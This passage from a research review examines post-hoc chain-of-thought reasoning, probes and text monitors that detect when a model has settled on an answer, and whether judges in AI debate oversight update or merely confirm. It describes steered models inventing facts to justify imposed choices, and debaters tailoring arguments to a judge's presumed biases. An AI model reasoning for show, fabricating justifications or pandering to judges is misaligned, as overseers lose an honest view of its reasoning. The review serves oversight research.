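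Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that debates often break this rule. Three agents, all copies of one model, read a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for the five diseases they thought most likely out of 42. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then revised. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from about 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value.

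To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu suppose that each agent has a hidden anchor, a probability for each disease towards which it drifts whatever its neighbour believes. In every round, the agent updates as follows:

new belief = old belief + α × (neighbour's belief − old belief) + β × (anchor − old belief)

Here α is the pull of the neighbour and β the pull of the anchor. Suppose all three agents start at 0.60 with an anchor of 0.95, and β is 0.34, about the average in the experiment. The neighbours agree, so they exert no pull. The anchor closes 34% of the remaining gap each round, so belief rises to 0.72 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.91 after five. If β is zero, the agents average their views. If the anchor equals their first answer, they are attached to that answer.

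In 77% of the Llama runs, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose at least 0.10 above the highest starting value, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. Pokharel and Dantu also fitted their equation to some runs and used it to predict the changes in others. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation, compared with about 5% for the standard models. It did no better than the standard models for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss. The evidence for a hidden anchor therefore comes almost entirely from one 2024 model on ten medical cases.

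Even so, the Llama runs count against the simplest form of ratification, in which agents state a view and then defend it, because the agents' stated beliefs moved well beyond anything they had said at the start. But the runs are compatible with a subtler form, in which an anchor is fixed before the discussion and pulls the agent towards it whatever its neighbour argues. The debate would then only bring out a conclusion that the model was already inclined to reach but had not yet stated.

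Genuine updating could also take beliefs outside the starting range. For example, three doctors might be choosing between two equally likely diseases, where each has run a different test and is 60% sure of the same disease. Each test gives odds of 1.5, so together they give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and all three doctors should become 77% sure. The agents, however, were copies of one model that had read the same symptoms, so agreement with a neighbour gave them little reason to become more confident.

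Another explanation is the attachment to one's own answer that Kumaran and colleagues measured. Each agent saw its own previous diagnosis in every round, which can raise confidence even without an anchor or neighbour. The agents had a neighbour to read in all 90 runs, so we can't tell what would have happened if each had revised alone. Random variation probably raises the result too, because the measure is the highest value that any of the three agents reached in any of the five rounds.

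Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they inferred the anchor from the agents' stated probabilities and did not observe it inside the model. They also found no link between how much beliefs moved and how accurate the final answers were. Llama's beliefs moved the most, but its groups ended on the right disease in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models. In at least a third of the Llama runs, confidence in the right disease rose well above its starting range at some point, but the group still settled on a different disease.

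An anchor might be the model's considered reading of the symptoms, which takes a few rounds to show in its stated probabilities, rather than a prejudice. Researchers could test this by changing the symptoms while keeping the neighbour's messages the same. They could also do the reverse to see whether the messages affect the diagnosis. If only changing the symptoms altered the final diagnosis, the agents would be responding to the evidence in the question but not to each other.

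## Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A model that reasons alone can also ratify an early verdict. The hidden anchor that Pokharel and Dantu proposed would pull an agent towards a conclusion whatever its neighbour argued. If something similar happens inside a single model, the model could weigh alternatives, raise doubts and resolve them in its chain of thought without affecting its answer. Text that a model writes after its answer is fixed is called post-hoc reasoning. It can read exactly like real deliberation, so researchers have to compare it with other evidence of whether the model has already settled on an answer.

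### Three ways to find when an answer forms

The most direct method is forced answering. Researchers cut the chain of thought at some point, add the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, and then add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model has to answer from what it has written so far. By repeating this after every sentence, they can plot how the probability of each answer changes. On the cube question, a model might give D a probability of 0.3 at the start and 0.95 once it has factorised 1001, which would suggest that the factorisation produced the answer. If the model gave D 0.95 before writing anything, it didn't need the factorisation. The method's weakness is that it forces an answer when the model might otherwise have gone on considering several.

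Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, avoid the interruption. Researchers train them on many finished chains of thought to predict each chain's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and then apply them partway through new chains.

The third method uses only the text. A second model, called a monitor, reads the reasoning so far and reports which answer, if any, the first model has settled on. A monitor has the same information as a human reader. If a probe can predict the answer long before a monitor can, the model settled on its answer before its written reasoning showed it.

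### Easy recall and hard science

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied all three methods to two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They took the questions from a corrected version of MMLU, where many questions require only recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, an especially hard subset of GPQA. A probe using a single position in the text did little better than chance, so they used one that combines the model's activity across all the text up to that point.

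On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, while the monitor could not identify it until later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues summarised the contrast by averaging the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose through each chain. A value near zero means each stretch of text improved both predictions about equally. The value is high on MMLU because the probe's accuracy had little room to rise, while the monitor's was still rising toward it.

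| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose internal answer and text diverged to some extent even on hard questions. The measure also compares only rates of change, so a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount would score zero.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show the difference between reasoning written after the answer is settled and reasoning that changes the answer. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the same option a probability above 90% from the first step to the last. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the model at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, its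 reasoning brought up the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched.

In larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, the answer became readable earlier in MMLU responses, probably because those models have memorized more facts. Whether a question is easy therefore depends on the model. The strongest models of late 2026 may be able to answer from memory some GPQA questions that DeepSeek-R1 had to work out. If so, more of their reasoning on that benchmark would come after the answer is settled.

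At the other extreme, Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that small open models, tested mostly on multi-step school maths problems, settled on their answers early in fewer than 5% of cases.

### Moments of backtracking

Chains of thought often contain phrases such as "wait" or "actually", which look like moments when the model reconsiders. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label these moments in 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, then compared two groups. In 215 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or above throughout. The other 307 showed more doubt.

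Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps in the confident group and 4.5% in the other. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these moments usually reflect real uncertainty. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't support that. A confident response of fifty steps would still contain about one such moment on average.

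The timing is even less clear. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, written reconsiderations were twice as common shortly after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times, which suggests the text followed an internal change. This pattern disappeared on GPQA, and for GPT-OSS the reconsiderations tended to come before the jumps. The results also depended heavily on the size of jump and length of text the researchers chose to count. A phrase such as "wait" is therefore weak evidence that a model is changing its mind at that moment.

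### The sentence that settles the answer

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science problems. The models' confidence usually rose in one abrupt step, after a sentence the paper calls the commitment boundary. For GPT-OSS 20B on maths problems, the largest increase after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, the boundary fell closer to the middle of the reasoning than to the end. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the text, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

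Before the boundary, many chains passed through one or more answers that the model later abandoned. If forced to answer at those points, the model would have given these answers with an average probability of 0.69. Chains with such intermediate answers were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the text was full of hedging and rechecking, but the forced answer hardly changed.

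These chains are not typical, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning and those where reasoning added little confidence. Even on the remaining problems, where the model needed to reason, much of what it wrote came after the answer had stabilised. Similarly, in a 2025 study described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), 30% to 60% of reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to maths problems.

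Scalena and colleagues also altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition maths problems and made the model answer again. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers damaged the early reasoning, they also deleted everything after it, so no intact version remained. When they damaged the later reasoning, the correct early part was still there. Even so, damaging half the numbers in the later text changed 28% of answers, so the model was still using that text.

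### Checks that mostly confirm the first answer

The evidence about early answers in *Reasoning Theater* came largely from inside the model. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) looks at what reasoning models do after they have written down an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to find every point where a chain reached a candidate answer, and people who checked a sample judged that 94% of the points had been identified correctly. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection.

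More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points over the first candidate answer.

The first of these figures is weaker evidence against reflection than it looks, because even a perfect checker confirms an answer that is already right. Suppose a model gets the first answer right in 75 of 100 chains, and each chain contains three reflections. If the model checks perfectly, the first reflection corrects all 25 mistakes. Only 25 of the 300 reflections change the answer, and the rest, almost 92%, confirm it.

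The gain in accuracy is more informative. The perfect checker in this example would gain 25 points, but the real models gained at most 3.5, so they kept most of their wrong first answers or replaced them with other wrong ones. Part of the reason may be that the first answer stays in the model's text while it checks, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models are attached to earlier answers they can see.

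A first candidate answer can come at the end of a long derivation, and in the study it came later in the chain on harder problems. The study therefore doesn't show that models decide first and reason afterwards. Models wrote more reflections on the easier problems, where there were fewer mistakes to catch.

Reflections seem to help more in training than in use. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning chains that either stopped at the first candidate answer or continued as far as the sixth, with the same total amount of text. Final accuracy was about 4 points higher with the longer chains, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better corrections.

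Models can skip some of their checking with little loss of accuracy. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) prevented five models from writing "wait" whenever the word had a low probability. The models' outputs became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter at nearly the same accuracy. The models could still write "wait" when it was more probable, so this doesn't show that all checks are unnecessary.

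Maths problems have one right answer, so they are fairly easy to check. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models the more open task of writing or finding trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, without copying from a well-known psychological test. Only 59 of the 256 initial questions met the rules. The models then had to explain each failure and try again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed second attempts failed for the same type of reason as the first. Models marketed for their reasoning ability improved no more than the others.

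The software in that experiment helped the models by telling them which questions had failed. On the other hand, if most failures were of one type, many repeats would occur by chance. The result is good evidence that a model can write a critique of its work without acting on the critique, but it doesn't measure how often a model would notice the fault unaided.

### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

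In two 2026 studies, researchers applied probes at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and then tried to change its answer by intervening on its internal activity.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used five small Gemma and Qwen models that were not trained to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for sports. They were only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most.

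The researchers also used the probe to try to change the model's answers. The probe corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity that separates future "yes" answers from future "no" answers. They added a multiple of this direction at every step while the model wrote, a technique called steering. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding an equally large random direction. At high strengths, random directions still reversed up to about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were damaged and guessing.

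Steering also changed the reasoning text. In one example, the model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible, but under steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. In other cases it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Most responses weren't fluent defences of the new answer, though. In a sample of 200 classified responses, 108 combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

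Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small models that reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models chose whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Probes predicting this choice before the first word of reasoning scored above 0.9 on the same scale for both models on both benchmarks. The choice predicted at the start matched the choice predicted at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the models may have changed course in up to a fifth of cases.

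Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect was specific to the choice about tools. When steering pushed a model towards calling a tool, the reasoning often contained invented facts that supported the new choice. In one test, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music, but with steering it wrote in its reasoning that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

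These experiments show that a model can write a case for a choice that an experimenter imposed, much like Yudkowsky's clever arguer. They are weaker evidence about normal reasoning because both studies applied the intervention throughout the text. It could therefore have changed the arguments or the final answer directly, rather than through an early decision.

One result suggests that the reasoning text contributed to the effect of steering. At the strongest setting on one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call reversed 62% of choices when the model reasoned first and 29% when it answered without reasoning. Steering it away from a call reversed 49% with reasoning and 18% without. This is probably because the model read each steered sentence before writing the next one.

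Cox and colleagues had much less success with a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Their probes were considerably weaker than for the other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering reversed hardly more answers than steering in a random direction did. They suggest that such models work out the answer mostly within the chain of thought. This fits the results on hard questions, but the failure may also have a technical cause. GPT-OSS 20B processes each fragment of text with only part of its network, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different method.

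### Predictable answers that can still change

A model's answer may still be open to change even when researchers can predict it early. Suppose a model forms a first impression, checks it carefully, and finds a mistake in 5 of 100 cases. A probe that reads the first impression will predict the final answer 95% of the time. Yet in any of the other 95 cases, the model would have changed its answer if it had found a mistake. By the counterfactual criterion, this model is updating, and the probe's high accuracy shows only that the model's first impressions are good.

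A probe that appears to detect a model's decision may only detect its next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model's internal activity must contain the word it is about to write. They examined moments in a logic task just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate. A probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, but a similar probe identified the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

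This objection applies more in some settings than in others. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using a probe that took all the reasoning so far as input, the probe predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next option to appear. That setting is closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*.

A probe can also predict an answer from features of the question, even when the model has not made a decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) controls for this with a prediction based on the text alone, which scored 0.63 for a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. Probes scored 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and 0.98 at its end. In that case, there was no sign of an early decision beyond what could be predicted from the text.

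The best way to test whether an answer is still open is to give the model a reason to change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning on the anachronism questions with an ellipsis, 2% to 14% of answers changed, so the models rarely needed written reasoning to reach their answers. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, 52% to 78% changed, even though the probes had predicted the early answers to these same questions almost perfectly.

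The substituted text never stated the answer it implied, a precaution that matters because small models tend to copy a stated conclusion. When Garcia gave models correct worked solutions that ended with a wrong final line, those with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer. A model with 32 billion followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, the models had to answer as soon as the misleading reasoning ended. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, let the model continue. They took 90 points in the reasoning of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 at which it would have answered a maths problem correctly if forced to answer, and inserted a false claim that it had made an error and that the answer was something else. The model was then right in only 32.2% of cases when forced to answer immediately,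 but in 93.6% when allowed to go on reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the false claim.

Forced answering would have suggested that the model had changed its mind, when it had only been interrupted before it could check the claim. The result also shows that keeping an answer can result from good reasoning. The claim came with no supporting argument, so the model had no reason to accept it. To tell good reasoning apart from inertia, researchers would have to insert a valid correction where the model is wrong and see whether it accepts that more readily than an unsupported claim.

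Without any planted claim, right answers were quite stable. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the same model had a correct answer and generated four new continuations from each. In 348 cases, all four kept the answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a similar test that also covered wrong answers. Researchers cut each chain partway and had the model finish it again. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones, so early verdicts were not equally fixed regardless of their merits.

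Even an exact definition of commitment leaves this question open. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, compare the probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no" as continuations at each point in its text:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A δ of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88% for "yes", and a δ of −2 to 88% for "no". The researchers define commitment as the first point at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and doesn't switch sides before that answer appears. On simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, Qwen3-4B reached this point an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its answer appeared. This point is identified from the finished text, so the preference may still have been reversible when the model reached it.

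### The case for settling early

Cox and colleagues argue that post-hoc reasoning can be sensible, because a model with limited computing power gains little from re-deriving what it already has good reason to believe. If a later step contradicts a strong first impression, the step may well be wrong, so returning to the first impression can be the better choice. Similarly, a person who knows that Paris is the capital of France keeps that answer when a chain of clues seems to point to Lyon.

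Much of the evidence fits this defence. Early answers were common on recall questions and rarer where the model had to work something out. In *Reasoning Theater*, the probes' confidence also closely matched accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and cut the text by 68%.

Longer reasoning was also useful where the answer was still in doubt. Zhou and colleagues followed reasoning chains on maths problems that were still running after 2,048 tokens. Over the next 2,048 tokens, the accuracy of forced answers rose by 8.5 points for the small DeepSeek model and by 20.0 for a larger one. They also found that the drop in accuracy previous studies had reported in very long chains occurs mainly because easier problems finish early, leaving the harder ones.

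However, efficiency explains why a model settles early, but not why it keeps writing. If 68% of the text adds almost nothing, an efficient model would leave it out. Boppana and colleagues suggest that models keep writing because training rewards correct answers but does little to encourage them to be brief or to show how sure they are.

If so, different training should reduce the surplus. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes a method that penalises performative reasoning. It reduced the measured share of such reasoning from 27% to 8% on programming problems and from 53% to 47% on tool use. Accuracy on tool use rose by 3 points. On programming, accuracy rose in one test and fell from 21% to 18% in another, so the method's effect on programming accuracy is uncertain.

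The evidence doesn't show that the surplus text is dishonest. To be dishonest, the model would at least have to be able to tell how settled its answer was and then write something else. Researchers measured DeepSeek-R1's confidence with a probe, and nobody has shown that the model could have reported that confidence when it wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order".

The text can still mislead a reader without any dishonesty. Someone who sees a model go through four options three times will reasonably assume that its conclusion is better tested than a quick answer, but it may be the same quick answer written at greater length. A peer in a debate could therefore give it extra weight. The risk is greatest when the early answer is wrong, because the defence from efficiency depends on first impressions being right. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model also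 settled early on some wrong answers, and its preference for them was just as stable until the answer appeared.

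## Whether judges of a debate change their minds

In judged debate, the arguments have to be able to change the judge's mind, because developers hope to train models by rewarding the debater the judge picks. If the judge only confirms an earlier view, the reward depends on that view instead of the arguments, and models learn to tell judges what they already think. This failure is easy to miss because the verdicts will still be right whenever the judge started out right. It matters most on questions the judge would get wrong alone, which are the ones people want debate for.

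A judge may also have a prior view about the model instead of the question. A judge with no opinion on a point of surgery may still believe the model is nearly always right, and approve its answer for that reason.

### Judges who trust the model

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who start out with this kind of trust. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

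They first reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model helped. But on MMLU, participants who ended with the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one, and people who sent no messages did best. Harder questions may lead to longer conversations, but the pattern still suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

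That strategy can beat the model without any real oversight. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, on which the model is no more or less accurate than on the rest. If the person copies the model on everything else, the pair scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. That is five points more than the model scores alone, even though the person found no flaw in anything it wrote. The gain disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

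Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people, described more fully in an extended version of the paper. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four. Before the conversation, half the participants also read an argument by the model for each option, which amounts to a single-turn debate.

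Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, below the model's 75%. Hearing an answer from a source that is right 75% of the time should multiply the odds on that answer by 3. After the conversation, people who hadn't read the two arguments had typically multiplied the odds on the model's answer by about 5, and those who had read them by about 2.9. Reading both arguments seems to have brought people's trust in the model close to what its accuracy justified. The close match may be partly luck, because participants knew only that the model was usually right, and the conversation gave them other information.

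The two arguments also made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong. But they brought no significant benefit overall, and they made participants' stated confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. For 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Another 40, about a fifth of all participants, overcame the wrong answer through questioning. They got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both.

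In the main experiment, which did not involve a debate, 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, about the same as accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

The online research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it, but this is weak evidence from people who might not recognise a contradiction in an unfamiliar field. By Hart and Rinott's rule, confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen on average if people were using the evidence well. It did rise less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve of the questions, and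 a web search may have been especially misleading for those.

### Controversial claims with one adviser or two

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with strong opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, to decide whether specific claims about the disease were true. Each judge recorded a verdict and a confidence level, took part in three rounds of discussion, and then gave a final verdict. In a debate, two GPT-4o debaters argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single GPT-4o adviser defended an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. The judges could question the models, which had scientific sources to cite.

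| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The abstract of the first version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* presents 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics as improvements in accuracy, but these are debate's leads over consultancy, which uses a single adviser. Debate itself improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The lead among mainstream judges is larger because consultancy made them less accurate, and the lead among sceptics isn't statistically significant. The final version's abstract gives an overall lead of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and describes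 15.2 points as the most that mainstream judges gained, on COVID-19 claims only.

Rahman and colleagues measured how many judges switched answers, how many moved towards the truth, and how far confidence moved towards the truth on average. After a debate, mainstream judges switched 24% of their verdicts and sceptical judges switched 28%. Confidence moved about 15 points towards the truth in both groups. With a single adviser, confidence moved 7 points towards the truth among sceptics and 13 points away from it among mainstream judges.

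The published figures imply that about 45% of the verdicts that were wrong before a debate were right afterwards, while about 15% of the right ones became wrong, so these judges weren't just ratifying their first verdicts. But their early confidence mattered. Judges who were initially wrong changed their answer 62% of the time when their confidence was low and 33% of the time when it was high.

Among mainstream judges, debate and a single adviser each turned a wrong verdict into a right one in about 15% of sessions. But the single adviser turned a right verdict into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Debate's whole advantage in this group came from protecting verdicts that were already right, presumably because a second debater could answer the misleading one.

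The experiment provides less evidence about deeply held errors than its subject suggests. Before any discussion in the debate sessions, sceptics were only about two points less accurate than mainstream judges. Many of the claims were narrow, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and a general attitude to the pandemic is a poor guide to the answer. A harder test would use claims that one group gets systematically wrong.

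### How often the single adviser is wrong

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges agreed with the single adviser about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, participants ended up agreeing with the model's direct answer about 82% of the time when it was right and 62% when it was wrong. Although these rates are nearly the same, final accuracy was 60% in the first experiment and 71% in the second, mostly because the adviser was wrong half the time in the first and a quarter of the time in the second.

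Whether debate looks useful therefore depends largely on what it is compared with. If Rahman and colleagues' adviser had been right a proportion p of the time and judges had trusted it to the same degree, the judges' accuracy would have been 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p). This equals debate's 70% when p is about 0.7. With a more accurate adviser, judges would have done better than with debate.

In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, as a chatbot does in ordinary use. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which any oversight method beat open consultancy. Making the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time is a reasonable way to simulate a model that tries to mislead. But if debate beats such an adviser, that doesn't show that debate improves on trusting a mostly reliable model.

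### Debaters' beliefs and the judge's

The case for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that debaters aren't lying if they believe the false claim they defend, and they may argue as well as an honest opponent. They used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key, to test whether models argue more persuasively for what they believe.

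Researchers asked each of four models every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145 of 300. Before some debates, a model read a description of a judge whose values clashed with its belief, then chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often chose the side that would suit the judge, but they rarely chose that side when they had no description.

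The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and did not play the character in the description. The experiment therefore shows how debaters adapt to a judge they expect to be biased, but not whether they can change such a judge's mind.

All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the assumption about lying. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the ones that went against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. If the judge had decided on argument quality, the better-rated arguments should have won more often.

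A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. Language models are trained on similar text and probably hold many of the same moral views, so a debater defending its own belief may also be defending the judge's. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the same side of a question whichever models were arguing. Its verdicts on a question agreed 84.5% of the time across simultaneous debates, 85.9% across sequential debates and 77.7% across consultancies. If these figures measure how often it chose its more common verdict, a judge choosing at random would get between 58% and 64%.

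Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. One side of some dilemmas may also be much easier to defend, which would produce the same pattern even with an open-minded judge. They didn't ask the judge for its own answers before the debates, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The arguments and their format did have some influence. OpenAI's o3 won over 70% of the time, so a skilled debater could sway at least some verdicts. In sequential debates, the judge also favoured whichever model spoke second in nearly every match-up, although having the last word has nothing to do with which side is right.

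### What a weak judge does with a critic

Code and logic puzzles have answers that a program can check, so researchers can see whether a debate moved the judge in the right direction. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results on such tasks. Judges did worse with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the proposed answers did at least as well as those who read a debate or a consultancy. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to accept a plausible argument, and reading a debate strengthened this tendency.

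*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a later experiment with a different format. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer, and another copy acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an account of an early version of the work, explains that the researchers had given up on debates between two proposers because neither had a reason to engage with the other when the judge scored each only on its own final answer.

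Elasky and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify right answers and wrong ones. A judge that approves every answer when 70 of 100 are right is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table shows how much higher judges scored with debate than with consultancy, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves, according to a review of their written reasoning.

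| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

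The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt but remained significant. In the three pairs that benefited, debate helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. Their critics were also better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. These two problems occurred together, so it is unclear from these five pairs which mattered more.

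Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one case of each kind in *When does debate help a weak judge?* In the first, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, reached when every other point connects directly to the root, but the proposer's program rejected only values of s less than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs and approved it. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested testing n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this example and changed its verdict to reject the program.

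In the other case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that looked careful but included a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not have. Because of this invented rule, the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

These written checks are imperfect evidence of updating even among the better judges. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score. A judge that simply adopted the critic's verdicts would match that score exactly, while one that checked every objection would probably catch some of the critic's mistakes and might score higher. The tree example suggests real checking, but some of the gain could be conformity to a better-informed model. Such conformity would be harmless with these critics, which rarely invented objections,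 but dangerous with a critic that was trying to mislead.

### First criticism and later rebuttals

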